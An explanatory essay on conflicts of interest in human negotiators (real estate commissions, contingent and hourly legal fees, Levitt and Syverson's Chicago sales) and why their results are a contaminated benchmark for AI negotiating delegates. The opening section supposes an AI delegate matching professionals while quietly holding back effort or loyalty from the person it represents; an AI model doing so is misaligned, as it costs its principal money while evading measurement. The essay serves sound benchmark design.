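# Conflicts of interest in human negotiators and their use as a benchmark for AI delegates

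## What an expert benchmark measures and how it can be contaminated

Many people hire a professional to negotiate for them, such as a real estate agent to sell a house or a lawyer after a car injury, hoping for a better result than they could get alone. But the usual ways of paying these professionals do not fully align their interests with the client's. Economists have studied this mismatch for decades. It now also matters for judging how well AI systems negotiate, because they have begun to do so for people over refunds, bills and second-hand goods.

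A skilled human professional is the obvious candidate for a standard by which to judge AI delegates, and AI developers already use professionals this way for other work. In OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts in 44 occupations, including lawyers and real estate agents, ranked unlabelled work by professionals and AI models. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people, so it does not cover negotiation. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a 2026 test of AI negotiators, names attorneys and real estate agents as examples for them to follow. But Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, found that real estate agents sold their own homes for more than their clients' comparable homes, a finding that is still disputed. If professionals do hold something back from clients, an AI delegate could match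 their performance while also holding something back from the person it represents.

### Principals, representatives and agency costs

A principal is the person someone else negotiates for; professionals say "client". Lawyers and economists call the person negotiating for the principal the agent. Since that word now also covers AI programs, "representative" is a clearer name for a human professional who negotiates for a principal, and "AI delegate" for an AI system that negotiates or transacts for one. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, the representative acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and has a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit.

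In practice the control is loose. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, attributes this to discretion that the principal cannot easily observe. People hire experts for skills they lack, so they have trouble checking the expert's work. Removing the discretion would protect them but waste the expertise they are paying for.

The agency cost is what the principal loses through this divergence of interests, including the expense of guarding against it. Jensen and Meckling (1976) divided it into three parts in *Theory of the Firm*. They wrote about company managers and shareholders, but named the real estate market as another place where the problem arises.

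- **Monitoring costs** are what the principal spends to keep the representative in line. A seller who pays for an independent valuation is monitoring. So is one who steers the representative with rules or a cleverly designed fee.
- **Bonding costs** are what the representative spends to guarantee good conduct, or to guarantee compensation for bad conduct. Audited accounts are an example, and so are contract terms that limit the representative's own freedom to decide.
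- **Residual loss** is the money value of what the principal still loses after all that, because the representative's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

Sitkoff illustrates how residual loss arises with a real estate agent on a 5 percent commission. The agent could raise the sale price by $1,000 with $100 worth of extra effort. Her share of the increase would be only $50, so she does not make the effort, and the seller loses the $950 that would have remained after commission. An owner selling her own house would have made the effort.

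A record of sale prices captures the residual loss but little of the monitoring and bonding costs. The client bears monitoring costs in time and money, while bonding costs fall first on the representative. The fee is separate from these costs because it is the price of a service, and a client would owe something for that service even to a perfectly loyal representative. Any comparison of results therefore has to state whether they are measured before or after fees.

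Jensen and Meckling also warned against treating a positive agency cost as waste. Such costs are "an unavoidable result of the agency relationship" and look inefficient only when compared with an imagined world in which obedience costs nothing. A client who loses $5,000 to a representative's divided interests but gains $20,000 from her skill has made a good bargain, so agency costs are not in themselves a reason to stop hiring professionals. The argument is weaker when the human result becomes a target for a machine, because the unavoidable amount depends on what it costs to monitor and motivate a particular kind of representative. That amount could be smaller for an AI delegate that earns no commission, or larger for some other reason.

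### How representatives earn their fees

A commission is a share of the price, due when the sale goes through. In the American practice that Levitt and Syverson described, it was usually 6 percent, split evenly between the buyer's and seller's real estate agents. The seller's agent then paid about half of her 3 percent to her firm and kept roughly 1.5 percent, or $6,000 on a $400,000 house.

Lawyers often work for a contingent fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers. If the share is one third, a $90,000 settlement gives the lawyer $30,000 and the client $60,000. An hourly fee depends only on the time worked, so forty hours at $300 an hour cost the client $12,000 whatever the result. A flat fee, such as $5,000 for the whole negotiation, depends on neither time nor result.

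None of these arrangements lets the representative keep all of an extra dollar won for the client. A commission or contingent fee passes on a fraction of it, and an hourly or flat fee passes on nothing. Sitkoff concludes that only selling the house to the real estate agent would completely remove the divergence between the agent's and client's interests. But few agents could bear the risk of buying their clients' homes, and the client would have to trust the agent to name an honest purchase price.

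Conflicts can also arise from dual agency, in which one real estate agent or brokerage represents both the buyer, who wants a low price, and the seller, who wants a high one.

### The same price from two different failings

A party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept, which is the lowest price for a seller and the highest for a buyer. Suppose a seller would take as little as $400,000 and a buyer would pay up to $440,000. The prices in between form the bargaining range. Any of them leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal, and the negotiation decides how they split the $40,000 difference. If the buyer's limit were $390,000, there would be no bargaining range, and a loyal representative would walk away.

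Suppose two representatives, Adams and Baker, each handle this sale and each get $420,000. Adams could have got $435,000, but she urged her client to accept the lower offer because she wanted to close the deal before her holiday. Baker tried his best for his client, and $420,000 was the most he could get. Adams fell short in fidelity, the extent to which a representative uses her skill and information for the principal's ends. Baker's shortfall was in competence, which is how good a result a representative could get if he tried.

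A line of arithmetic separates the two. Let *V* be the best price anyone could have achieved, *C* the price this representative could have got by trying, and *P* the price actually agreed. Then

*V* − *P* = (*V* − *C*) + (*C* − *P*)

where the first bracket is the shortfall in competence and the second the shortfall in fidelity. With *V* at $440,000, Adams's $20,000 shortfall consists of $5,000 in competence and $15,000 in fidelity. Baker's is all competence. Sales records contain *P* and neither of the other two quantities, so they cannot tell Adams from Baker.

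Chance also makes it harder to judge an agent by the outcome. When a house fails to sell at the hoped-for price, Sitkoff notes, the owner can seldom tell whether the real estate agent made too little effort, the asking price was too high or the market slumped. Microsoft scores the process of a negotiation as well as its outcome for much the same reason, because the outcome alone "conflates skill with luck".

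The law makes a similar distinction. *Lawyers as Fiduciaries* (2009) separates a lawyer's duties of competence and diligence from the duty of loyalty. These categories do not match competence and fidelity exactly. A representative who could try harder but does not is withholding skill, which is a failure of fidelity, though a lawyer might call it a failure of diligence. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which tests AI delegates against criteria from agency law, also reports diligence separately from loyalty. A delegate can therefore score high on loyalty in the legal sense while making much less effort than it could.

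The law judges care and loyalty by different standards, and this difference matters for a benchmark. For the duty of care, Sitkoff explains, courts look to the norms and practices of the trade and ask what a reasonable person with the relevant skills would have done. For the duty of loyalty, they look to the interests of the principal, and it is no defence that colleagues behave the same way. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1928 that courts had kept the conduct of fiduciaries "at a level higher than that trodden by the crowd". Sitkoff treats such language as moralizing rhetoric around a rule whose main function is deterrence, but the two standards differ even without the rhetoric. What skilled professionals ordinarily do is therefore a sensible measure of competence but a suspect measure of loyalty, even before anyone has estimated agency costs.

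### Three possible standards

The client-work baseline consists of the results that skilled professionals get for paying clients. It is the easiest standard to collect because sales records and case files contain many such results, but it mixes skill with agency costs in unknown proportions.

The own-account baseline consists of the results that the same professionals get when they negotiate for themselves. The conflict disappears because the professional keeps the whole gain from a better price. In Levitt and Syverson's phrase, a real estate agent selling her own home "wants to pursue the first-best". She may still fall short of it by misjudging the market or misreading a buyer, and the baseline includes these mistakes. It also reflects her tastes. If she is more patient than a typical client, she may hold out for a price that the client would not have thought worth the wait. The baseline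 exists only where professionals negotiate for themselves, as real estate agents do when they sell their own homes. An injury lawyer seldom has an injury claim of her own to settle.

The third standard is the best achievable result, which a fully skilled and fully loyal negotiator would get. It includes no agency costs or mistakes, but computing it requires knowing both sides' limits. In a real house sale, the seller's side does not know the most the buyer would have paid. The seller's own limit can also be unreliable, because she may have set it on her real estate agent's advice, and any bias in that advice would affect a score measured from that limit.

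Designers of artificial negotiations can set each side's limit themselves. Microsoft scores a deal 1 if it lands at the end of the bargaining range that most favours the principal and 0 if it lands at the opposite end. Liu uses the fraction (*v* − *r*)/(*v\** − *r*), where *v* is the deal's value, *r* is the principal's reservation value and *v\** is the best value that a faithful delegate can reach in that scenario. Liu can calculate *v\** because a script fixes how the other side concedes. A good and faithful delegate can therefore reach Liu's maximum score against that particular opponent, but to reach Microsoft's as a seller, it would often have to know the buyer's limit without being told.

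The choice of standard can completely change the verdict on an AI delegate. In the earlier house sale example, a delegate might sell for $420,000. Its score is its $20,000 gain over the seller's $400,000 limit, divided by the gain from selling at the standard's price. The figures used here for what professionals get are invented.

| Standard | Price under that standard | Score of the AI delegate | What the standard contains |
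|---|---|---|---|
| Client-work baseline | $420,000 | 100% | Skill, mistakes and agency costs |
| Own-account baseline | $432,000 | 63% | Skill, mistakes and the professional's own tastes |
| Best achievable result | $440,000 | 50% | Neither mistakes nor agency costs |

A second AI delegate that sold for $432,000 would do exactly as well as an ordinary professional with no conflict of interest. But it would score 160 percent against the client-work baseline, which would make its bargaining look superhuman.

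### Contamination

A benchmark for AI delegates is contaminated when its standard of fidelity comes from people whose own results already contain agency costs. Work psychologists have long known the general problem. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), defines criterion contamination as the presence of extraneous elements in the standard itself. Suppose an employer checks whether a reasoning test predicts good decisions at work by comparing test scores with supervisors' ratings. A supervisor who already knows who got the top score may rate that person higher, and the rating is then no longer an independent check. The text also lists criterion deficiency, the omission of something pertinent from the standard. Sale price has this defect too, because it leaves out how long the seller had to wait.

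AI researchers usually use "contamination" to mean that a model has already seen test items, or material close to them, in training, so a good score may reflect memory. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses the word this way. A new, unpublished negotiation would avoid this problem, but a designer could still score it against a human standard contaminated by conflicts of interest. The review also recommends that a benchmark measure the target phenomenon and nothing else, with a separate measure for each component. A benchmark for AI delegates should therefore score fidelity and competence separately.

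The client-work baseline is still the right one for a homeowner choosing between a real estate agent and an AI delegate, because she wants to know what each would get her, agency costs included. It misleads when someone treats an AI delegate that matches it as proven loyal.

A client's consent to a conflict of interest doesn't remove the conflict's effect from the client-work baseline. Under the American Law Institute's rules, conduct that would otherwise breach the duty of loyalty is allowed if the principal agrees to it after the representative has acted in good faith, disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly. The client may then have no grounds for complaint, but the price she gets still includes whatever the conflict cost her. If conflicts of interest change prices and settlements by a fraction of a percent, the baseline is nearly uncontaminated and its convenience should justify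 using it. But if they change them by several percent, an AI delegate could lose its client thousands of dollars on an ordinary house and still get a perfect score.

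## What fee contracts predict about a representative's advice

A fee contract shows what would pay the representative best, and so how far self-interest could move her advice away from what the client would want. A commission gives a real estate agent a reason to favor a quick sale. A lawyer's fee can encourage or discourage a quick settlement, depending on the type of fee, who pays for a trial and how the other side reacts. Finding out how many representatives act on these incentives requires records and experiments.

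### Commissions and the price of waiting

While a house is on the market, the seller's real estate agent pays for advertising and gives up time for viewings and open houses. Levitt and Syverson suppose that this costs her $200 a week. If she keeps 1.5 percent of the price, another week pays only if it raises the price by some amount *x* for which

0.015 × *x* > $200

The agent would break even on the wait if the price rose by $200 / 0.015, or $13,333. The seller would keep about $12,500 of that after a 6 percent commission, a return of more than 4 percent in one week on a $300,000 house. If the agent were selling her own house, an increase of slightly more than $200 would justify the wait.

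Levitt and Syverson compare this with sharecropping, in which a tenant farmer typically keeps half the crop. Some economists think that even a half share causes serious distortions, and most farmers and landowners deal with each other repeatedly, whereas a home sale is often a one-off. Still, the break-even increase of $13,333 is not a forecast of what clients lose. It depends on the assumed $200, and halving that assumption would halve it. The calculation also leaves out the agent's conscience and her hope of referrals, and waiting another week would rarely raise the price by that much anyway.

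A commission could lead a real estate agent to work less hard for clients than for herself, or to talk them into accepting early offers. Either would make clients' houses sell for less than the agent's own, but less effort would make the sales slower, while accepting early offers would make them faster. Levitt and Syverson predict lower prices and faster sales for clients, with the largest differences where the agent knows much more than the client.

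### Why clients may follow biased advice

Levitt and Syverson argue that a seller who understands all this may still do best to follow her agent's advice. They draw on a model by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The advice is "cheap talk", meaning it is free to give and binds nobody. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will in effect divide the possible facts into ranges and report only which range the truth lies in. The advice is therefore coarse but still informative, and under further assumptions it is more informative when the two parties' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

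When a seller has an offer in hand, the agent can credibly give only two pieces of advice, "accept" or "reject". She can't credibly add that the offer is superb, because she has an incentive to say so about every offer she wants accepted. Levitt and Syverson note that she could prove it by promising the seller an extra payment for accepting.

A hypothetical example shows why a seller follows her agent's advice. Suppose she must either accept today's offer or wait a week for another. She knows only that next week's offer is equally likely to be anything from $30,000 lower to $30,000 higher. Her agent knows the exact figure and recommends waiting only if it is more than $13,333 above today's offer. The example leaves out the commission and the seller's own costs of waiting.

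If the agent recommends waiting, the gain from waiting must be between $13,333 and $30,000, so the seller should wait. If the agent recommends accepting, waiting could bring anything from a $30,000 loss to a $13,333 gain, with an average loss of $8,333, so she should accept. Following the biased advice earns her about $6,000 more on average than deciding alone, while perfectly loyal advice would earn her $7,500 more. The bias therefore costs her about $1,500 on average. She can't recover this by distrusting the agent, because she can't tell when the advice to accept is wrong.

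Levitt and Syverson's argument holds only if the agent is sufficiently better informed than the client. If, for example, next week's offer could be at most $10,000 lower, a seller advised to accept would still gain $1,667 on average by waiting. She would then do better to wait whatever the agent said, and the advice would be useless to her. When the agent is sufficiently better informed, a client's willingness to take advice is poor evidence that the advice is loyal.

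### Contingent fees and early settlement

An injury lawyer faces a similar choice when the defendant offers to settle. Let *a* be the lawyer's share of the recovery. Let *V* now stand for the expected award at trial, averaged over winning and losing, and *C* for the further cost of a trial, which the lawyer bears. A settlement of *S* pays him *aS*, and a trial pays him *aV* − *C* on average. He gains from settling if

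*aS* > *aV* − *C*, which is the same as *S* > *V* − *C*/*a*

The client keeps the remaining share, 1 − *a*, of either sum and pays none of *C*. If she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average result, she gains from settling only if *S* > *V*.

Suppose the lawyer's share is one third, the expected award is $90,000 and the trial would cost him $12,000. His threshold is then $54,000, because a third of that is $18,000, the same as he would expect to make from a trial ($30,000 less $12,000 in costs). The client would get $36,000 from that settlement but $60,000 on average from a trial, so she wants to hold out for $90,000. The gap between their thresholds is three times the cost of the trial because the lawyer pays all of that cost and keeps only a third of what the trial brings in.

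The client's own threshold is also too high for the client and the representative as a pair. A trial would take $12,000 worth of time, so any settlement above $78,000 would leave them more to share than a trial would.

The same arithmetic discourages work on the case before trial. Johnson (1980), in *Lawyers' Choice*, imagines a lawyer on a 25 percent fee who can settle for $10,000 after five hours' work. Another 45 hours would raise the settlement to $20,000 and the client's share from $7,500 to $15,000. The lawyer earns $500 an hour for the first five hours and less than $60 an hour for the rest. If other cases pay him better than that, he will want the client to take the first offer.

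A flat fee for the whole case would be even worse in this respect. The lawyer would save $12,000 by avoiding a trial and gain nothing from a higher settlement, so he would have no financial reason to refuse any offer.

### Hourly fees and the opposite pull

If the client pays by the hour, she pays the $12,000 herself, so a trial is worth $78,000 to her on average and she should accept any offer above that. Suppose the defendant offers $85,000. Accepting would leave her $7,000 better off on average than going to trial, but the lawyer could bill another $12,000 by persuading her to refuse.

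Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001), in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients*, point out that a lawyer paid by the hour has no financial reason to prefer a trial if other work would pay him the same rate. Johnson doubts that this protects many clients. He argues that law firms often lack enough work to fill their time, and that a busy firm can hire junior lawyers and charge more for their hours than it pays them. Winning a new client also takes unpaid time, so another hour on an existing case is more profitable than an hour spent finding a new one. He expects firms to keep billing until the result looks barely acceptable to the client. One corporate lawyer told researchers that his firm sent a client a single-line bill each year, most recently for $985,000. *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation* records the complaint that courts encourage lawyers to delay settling when they base fees on hours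 worked.

### Clients who dislike risk

The analysis so far assumes that the client cares only about her average outcome. Many people would rather have a smaller sum for certain, and Johnson gives an example. A client has paid $200 in fees and can settle for $1,000, which would leave her $800. A trial would cost another $600 and give her an 80 percent chance of winning $3,000. On average she would end up with $1,600, twice what the settlement would leave her, but she would have a one in five chance of losing $800. A person of modest means might reasonably settle, and a loyal lawyer would respect that choice.

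Risk aversion can make a client willing to settle for as little as her contingent-fee lawyer would. Suppose the $90,000 expected award is really a 60 percent chance of $150,000. After the lawyer's third, the client faces a 60 percent chance of $100,000 and a 40 percent chance of nothing. If the least she would accept in place of that gamble is a certain $36,000, her minimum settlement is $54,000 before the fee, the same as the lawyer's. An outsider who saw the claim settle for $54,000 could not tell whether the lawyer had followed a cautious client's wishes or accepted less than a client more willing to take risks would have wanted.

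The client's attitude to risk also affects which fee suits her. If she loses at trial, she pays her lawyer $12,000 under an hourly fee and nothing under a contingent fee. Danzon (1983), in *Contingent Fees for Personal Injury Litigation*, showed that a risk-averse client is better off with a contingent fee, provided that lawyers are indifferent to risk and compete for her case on the result they offer. Part of a contingent fee is therefore a charge for insurance. Anyone who compares clients' net results under the two fees has to allow for the value of that insurance before calling the difference an agency cost.

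### Why theory does not settle the direction

The usual prediction, which Polinsky and Rubinfeld have also made, is that contingent-fee lawyers settle too often and for too little. The threshold calculation behind it takes the expected award as given, but a contingent-fee lawyer would also work too little at trial. In a companion article, *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers* (2002), Polinsky and Rubinfeld show that the lawyer's settlement demand can be too high once this reduced effort is included.

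Polinsky and Rubinfeld's 2001 version of the note includes a numerical example. The award is $15,000 if the client wins. Ten hours of work at trial give her a 30 percent chance of winning, and 90 hours give her a 90 percent chance. Each hour costs $100. The defendant's trial costs have a 60 percent chance of being $3,000 and a 40 percent chance of being $15,000, and only the defendant knows which. The client's side makes a single settlement demand, which the defendant accepts if a trial would cost at least as much on average.

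A knowledgeable client who paid by the hour would buy all 90 hours if the case went to trial. Every defendant would then expect to lose $13,500 plus costs, so even one with low costs would pay $16,500 to settle. The client would demand that sum and be certain to get it.

A lawyer on a 25 percent fee would work only ten hours, because the other 80 would cost him $8,000 and add just $2,250 to his expected fee. The defendant now expects to lose only $4,500 plus costs. The lawyer can demand $7,500, which any defendant would pay, or $19,500, which only a defendant with high costs would pay. He demands $19,500 because it earns him $2,025 on average, compared with $1,875 for the lower demand. That is $3,000 more than the knowledgeable client would have demanded, and the chance of settlement falls from 100 percent to 40 percent.

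The higher demand doesn't make him a better representative, since his client takes home $7,875 on average, less than half of what the knowledgeable client gets. She gets less because his threat of a trial is weak. But given that he will work only ten hours, the high demand is good for her, because a demand of $7,500 would leave her $5,625. The reversal also requires high costs to be rarer than low ones among defendants, by enough to outweigh the lawyer's ordinary wish to settle. Polinsky and Rubinfeld show that settlement demands can be too high, not that they usually are.

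Danzon gave another reason to doubt the usual prediction that lawyers paid a percentage will work too little once they have the case. That prediction holds if they compete for clients only by lowering their percentage. In her model, they compete instead on the amount the client will take home, and they have to deliver what they promise. The winning lawyer then works exactly the hours a fully informed client would have bought at an hourly rate.

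This promise is hard for an injury client to enforce because she seldom hires a lawyer twice and can't punish one who breaks it by taking her next case elsewhere. Lawyers who refer clients to specialists could punish the specialist for her, but Danzon found no systematic evidence of how common referrals were, and she treats perfect monitoring as an extreme case. Johnson considers the market for legal services far too imperfect for competition to have this effect.

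Small changes in the contract matter too. Many lawyers charge a higher percentage if a case goes to trial. One study put the usual range at 25 to 33 percent for a settlement and 33 to 40 percent for a trial, according to Bebchuk and Guzman (1996), in *How Would You Like to Pay for That?* Applied to the $90,000 case with $12,000 in trial costs, percentages within those ranges can reverse the conflict:

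| Fee terms | Lawyer gains from settling above | Risk-neutral client gains from settling above |
|---|---|---|
| One third in either case | $54,000 | $90,000 |
| One third for a settlement, 40% for a trial | $72,000 | $81,000 |
| 25% for a settlement, 40% for a trial | $96,000 | $72,000 |
| Hourly fee, lawyer has hours to spare | No amount | $78,000 |

In the third row, the lawyer is the one who would hold out, turning down a $90,000 offer that his client should be glad to take.

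The direction of the bias therefore depends on details such as the percentage at each stage, the lawyer's other work and the costs on the other side, which a label such as "contingent fee" does not reveal. The evidence on how lawyers behave is also mixed. *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort* (Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues, 1985) found that contingent-fee lawyers spent less time than hourly lawyers on cases worth $6,000 or less, but found no significant difference in larger cases. A benchmark designer can't assume that professionals' settlements are too low and adjust them upwards.

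### The alter ego lawyer

Johnson proposes a standard for judging whether a settlement is too low or a lawyer has worked too few hours. The standard is an imaginary "alter ego" lawyer whose only motive is to help the present client and who decides as she would if she were rational and fully informed. This lawyer works only as long as the next hour adds more to the client's expected recovery than it costs her. He aims for the largest recovery after costs, so he usually stops well before reaching the largest recovery possible.

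Johnson gives examples of lawyers doing too little and too much work by this standard. In the first, a lawyer who has spent $2,000 worth of time on a case accepts $10,000, when another $5,000 worth would probably have brought $25,000. In the second, the lawyer turns down the $10,000 even though the extra $5,000 worth of time would raise the recovery only to $12,000.

This definition of fidelity is attractive because it separates loyalty from zeal, but it is hard to apply. The lawyer has to estimate the cost and benefit of each step, the later steps it will require, and the opponent's likely response. Johnson thinks that even devoted lawyers would find these judgments too hard and fall back on simpler rules.

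Kritzer and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The standard compares the benefit of an hour's work with its cost to the client, but under a contingent fee an extra hour costs the client nothing. The client may have to pay expenses such as expert witnesses' fees, but in most cases these come to less than 10 percent of the bill. A perfect alter ego would therefore keep working as long as another hour added anything to the recovery. Johnson admits that the idea is "a bit strained" here, and he ends up comparing the contingent-fee lawyer with an alter ego who charges by the hour.

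In the $90,000 case, an alter ego on a one-third contingent fee would reject an offer of $85,000 and insist on a trial, spending $12,000 of his own time to win his client another $3,333 on average. No lawyer would knowingly agree to that, and a client who demanded it would have to pay a higher percentage from the start. A more sensible standard is $78,000, the least that a knowledgeable client would accept if she paid for the hours herself. A lawyer who owned the claim outright would settle for the same amount, since he would bear the whole cost and keep the whole award.

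Polinsky and Rubinfeld use this knowledgeable client as their benchmark, and in their 2001 article they design a fee that would meet it. The lawyer would bear the same fraction of the costs as he receives of the award. With a one-third fee, he would bear $4,000 of the $12,000 trial cost and, like the knowledgeable client, would gain from settling for more than $78,000. A third party would reimburse the rest in return for an upfront payment, so the client would owe nothing if she lost.

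Kritzer and colleagues also reject the assumption that lawyers respond only to money. Professional standards and a sense of responsibility restrain lawyers, who also need the client's consent for some decisions. Instead of using the ideal lawyer as a benchmark, the researchers propose comparing the hours worked under different fees in otherwise similar cases. This is practical, but they acknowledge that it can't show whether one group works too little or the other too much.

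### When the opponent reacts to the fee

The alter ego standard covers only the client and her lawyer. In a negotiation, the other side may know how the client pays her lawyer and adjust its offers accordingly, so a conflict of interest can change the offers as well as her lawyer's advice.

Bebchuk and Guzman give a simple example. A plaintiff expects $1,000 at trial. Her lawyer's time is worth $1 an hour, and a trial would take another 250 hours. The defendant makes one final offer. If she pays her lawyer by the hour, a trial is worth $750 to her, so the defendant offers $750. Under a contingent fee, a trial costs her nothing extra, so the defendant has to offer $1,000. If competition among lawyers keeps the expected fee equal to the value of the 50 hours worked before the talks, the lawyer earns $50 either way and the client keeps the extra $250.

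This works only if the client makes the decision. The contingent fee in the example is 5 percent, so a trial would pay the lawyer $50 for $250 worth of work. If the decision were his, he would accept almost any settlement. Bebchuk and Guzman concede that the effect they describe is less likely to outweigh the ordinary conflict of interest where lawyers control the case, and they make no claim about how large the effect is in practice.

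*Should Lawyers Lie to Their Clients?* (Okulicz, 2022) models a lawyer's cheap-talk advice to a plaintiff during settlement talks. The claim is worth $1,000 or $2,000 in court. The defendant and the plaintiff's lawyer know which, but the plaintiff doesn't. A trial costs each side $200. If the lawyer is perfectly loyal to the plaintiff, the defendant offers $800 for the weak claim and $1,800 for the strong one, and the plaintiff accepts.

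Suppose the lawyer privately gains $100 from going to trial. He will no longer recommend accepting $800 for the weak claim, and the plaintiff can't tell on her own whether such an offer is fair, so the defendant has to raise it to $900. The offer for the strong claim stays at $1,800, because the plaintiff knows she should accept that much whatever the lawyer advises. A small bias against trial changes nothing in this example. In Okulicz's model, a fee that removes the conflict altogether, like the one Polinsky and Rubinfeld propose, is never the best contract for the client.

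Some clients can also gain by letting their lawyer decide whether to settle. Choi (2003), in *Allocating Settlement Authority under a Contingent-Fee Arrangement*, studies fees that give the lawyer a higher percentage after a trial than after a settlement, as in the third row of the table. A lawyer on these terms holds out for a larger settlement than the client would, which can benefit the client when the defendant has the stronger bargaining position.

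Leshem (2009), in *Contingent Fees, Signaling and Settlement Authority*, considers a lawyer whose percentage never changes, which makes him keener to settle than his client. The plaintiff's side knows what the claim is worth and makes a single demand, while the defendant knows only the range of possible values. A plaintiff with a weak claim is therefore tempted to bluff by demanding more. The defendant discourages this by refusing higher demands more often, which leads to some needless trials. The more a refusal hurts whoever makes the demand, the fewer refusals are needed to deter bluffing.

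Let *D* be the defendant's trial cost and *m* the amount by which a demand exceeds the lowest honest one. The defendant accepts with probability *e*^(−*m*/*k*), where *k* is

- *D* if the client decides under a contingent fee, since a trial costs her nothing extra
- *D* + *C* if she decides and pays by the hour
- *D* + *C*/*a* if a contingent-fee lawyer decides

The same *C*/*a* that made the lawyer too willing to settle now makes his demands more believable. If each side's trial cost is $12,000, the lawyer's share is one third and the demand is $30,000 above the minimum, the defendant's chance of accepting is about 8 percent when the client decides under a contingent fee, 29 percent under an hourly fee and 54 percent when the contingent-fee lawyer decides. Each settlement gives the plaintiff's side the $12,000 the defendant saves by avoiding trial, and the client keeps two thirds of it.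 Leaving the decision to her contingent-fee lawyer is worth about $3,600 to her on average. Whether she also does better than with an hourly fee depends on the strength of her claim.

Leshem's result relies on strong assumptions. The client can monitor the lawyer's effort, so the lawyer doesn't neglect the case. The defendant knows the fee terms, and the plaintiff's side holds all the bargaining power in the basic model. Bebchuk and Guzman assume instead that both sides know the value of the claim and that the defendant may make the final offer, and in their model the client should keep control. Experiments on delegated bargaining can fix these conditions in advance, but court files rarely show what each side knew.

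The lawyer in Leshem's model still wants to avoid a trial more than his client does. The client profits because the defendant also knows this. A test that counted every departure from her preferences as disloyalty would therefore penalise the lawyer for making her better off.

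## Real estate agents' own homes compared with their clients' homes

Real estate agents mostly sell other people's houses, but sometimes they sell their own. An agent has the same skill and market knowledge in both sales, but she keeps almost all of any increase in the price only when the house is hers. If the two sales are otherwise alike, the shortfall in the price of the client's house is the client's cost from the conflict of interest.

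Few professions allow a comparison between the work people do for themselves and the work they do for clients. Surgeons, for example, do not operate on themselves. Real estate agents do sell their own homes, but they may own better houses than their clients, keep them in better repair or feel less pressure to sell. Any of these differences could change the price even if agents serve their clients as well as they serve themselves.

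### The Chicago sales

Levitt and Syverson used records from the Chicago area's multiple listing service, a shared database where real estate agents post houses for sale. The listings state whether the agent has an ownership interest in the house. They analyzed 98,038 sales of single-family homes in 34 suburbs between 1992 and 2002, and in about 3,330 of them the agent was selling her own property. They excluded houses that sold twice within three years, because agents who renovate and resell houses could have distorted the comparison.

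On the same city block, agents' own homes sold for about 12 percent more than other homes and took 15 days longer to sell. But agents also owned larger and newer houses, with more fireplaces and master bathrooms. Levitt and Syverson therefore ran a hedonic regression, which estimates what each feature adds to the price and then measures how much more an agent's own house fetched than its features predict. The gap shrank as they added controls:

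| What the comparison holds constant | Extra price for agents' own homes | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| City and year | 13% | 24 |
| Also size, such as bedrooms and garage | 4.8% | 17 |
| Also age, style and amenities | 4.2% | 11 |
| Also words in the listing | 3.8% | 10 |
| Also the city block | 3.7% | 9.5 |
| Also the individual agent | 2.9% | 6.5 |

In the best-known estimate, agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more than clients' homes, regardless of who sold them. That is about $7,700 on the median house, which sold for $208,000. The 2.9 percent estimate, about $6,000, fits the design better because it compares an agent's own homes with homes the same agent sold for clients.

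Levitt and Syverson also tried to estimate how much hidden quality might remain. Between the third and fifth rows of the table, the share of price variation that their regression explained rose from 88.6 to 95.8 percent, and the gap fell from 4.2 to 3.7 percent. If the remaining variation were related to agent ownership in the same way as the newly explained variation, accounting for all of it would still leave a gap of 3.4 percent.

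### Whether the incentive fits the gap

An agent's pay could explain these numbers. Levitt and Syverson assume that a listing costs an agent $200 a week, so another 9.5 days costs her about $271. If the wait raises the price of a client's house by $7,700, her 1.5 percent share is about $115, so she loses about $156 by waiting. When she sells her own house, she pays the same $271 but keeps nearly all of the $7,700. An agent who cared only about money would therefore wait when selling her own house but not a client's, as long as a listing costs her more than about $85 a week.

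The calculation is a weak test, however, because a price gap of 1 percent or 8 percent would have fitted the agent's incentives just as well. If waiting costs her $200 a week, she would be unwilling to wait 9.5 days for any price increase below about $18,000. Her pay could explain the gap, but the calculation does not rule out other explanations.

Impatience among clients would explain only a small part of the price gap. Levitt and Syverson calculate that a seller who gave up 3.7 percent of the price to sell 9.5 days sooner would be discounting the future at 140 percent a year. Even at 20 percent a year, a rate they consider high, the wait would account for only about half a percentage point of the gap.

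### Where the gap is larger

Levitt and Syverson tested in three ways their prediction that the gap is largest where clients know least.

The study first compared blocks by how much their houses differed in style. An owner can judge her home's value from her neighbours' sales if the houses are nearly identical, but not if hers is the only Victorian on the street. Agents' own homes sold for 4.3 percent more than clients' on the most varied third of blocks, compared with 2.3 percent more on the most uniform third. But hidden differences in quality are probably also larger on varied blocks, so the same pattern could appear even if agents' homes sold for more only because they were better houses.

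They then looked at the spread of the internet, which gave homeowners access to recent sale prices. The gap fell from 4.9 percent in 1992–1995 to 2.9 percent in 2000–2002, and the extra time on the market fell from 15 days to 2.5, which was not distinguishable from chance. In later data from Phoenix, however, the gap grew in each period, from 2.5 percent in 2000–2003 to 4.9 percent in 2010–2013, when property websites were far more common. The Phoenix comparison was similar but did not account for the words used in listings.

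The last test compared buyers who had an agent with buyers who did not. The price gap between agents' own homes and clients' homes was 5.2 percent when the buyer had no agent and 3.3 percent when the buyer had one. For clients' homes, the buyer's lack of an agent made no difference to the price. Levitt and Syverson suggest that agents take advantage of uninformed buyers when selling their own homes. When selling for a client, they have a reason to bargain less hard, because a buyer without an agent doubles their commission and hard bargaining might lose the sale. Hidden quality explains this result less easily, since there is no obvious reason for agents' best houses to attract buyers without agents.

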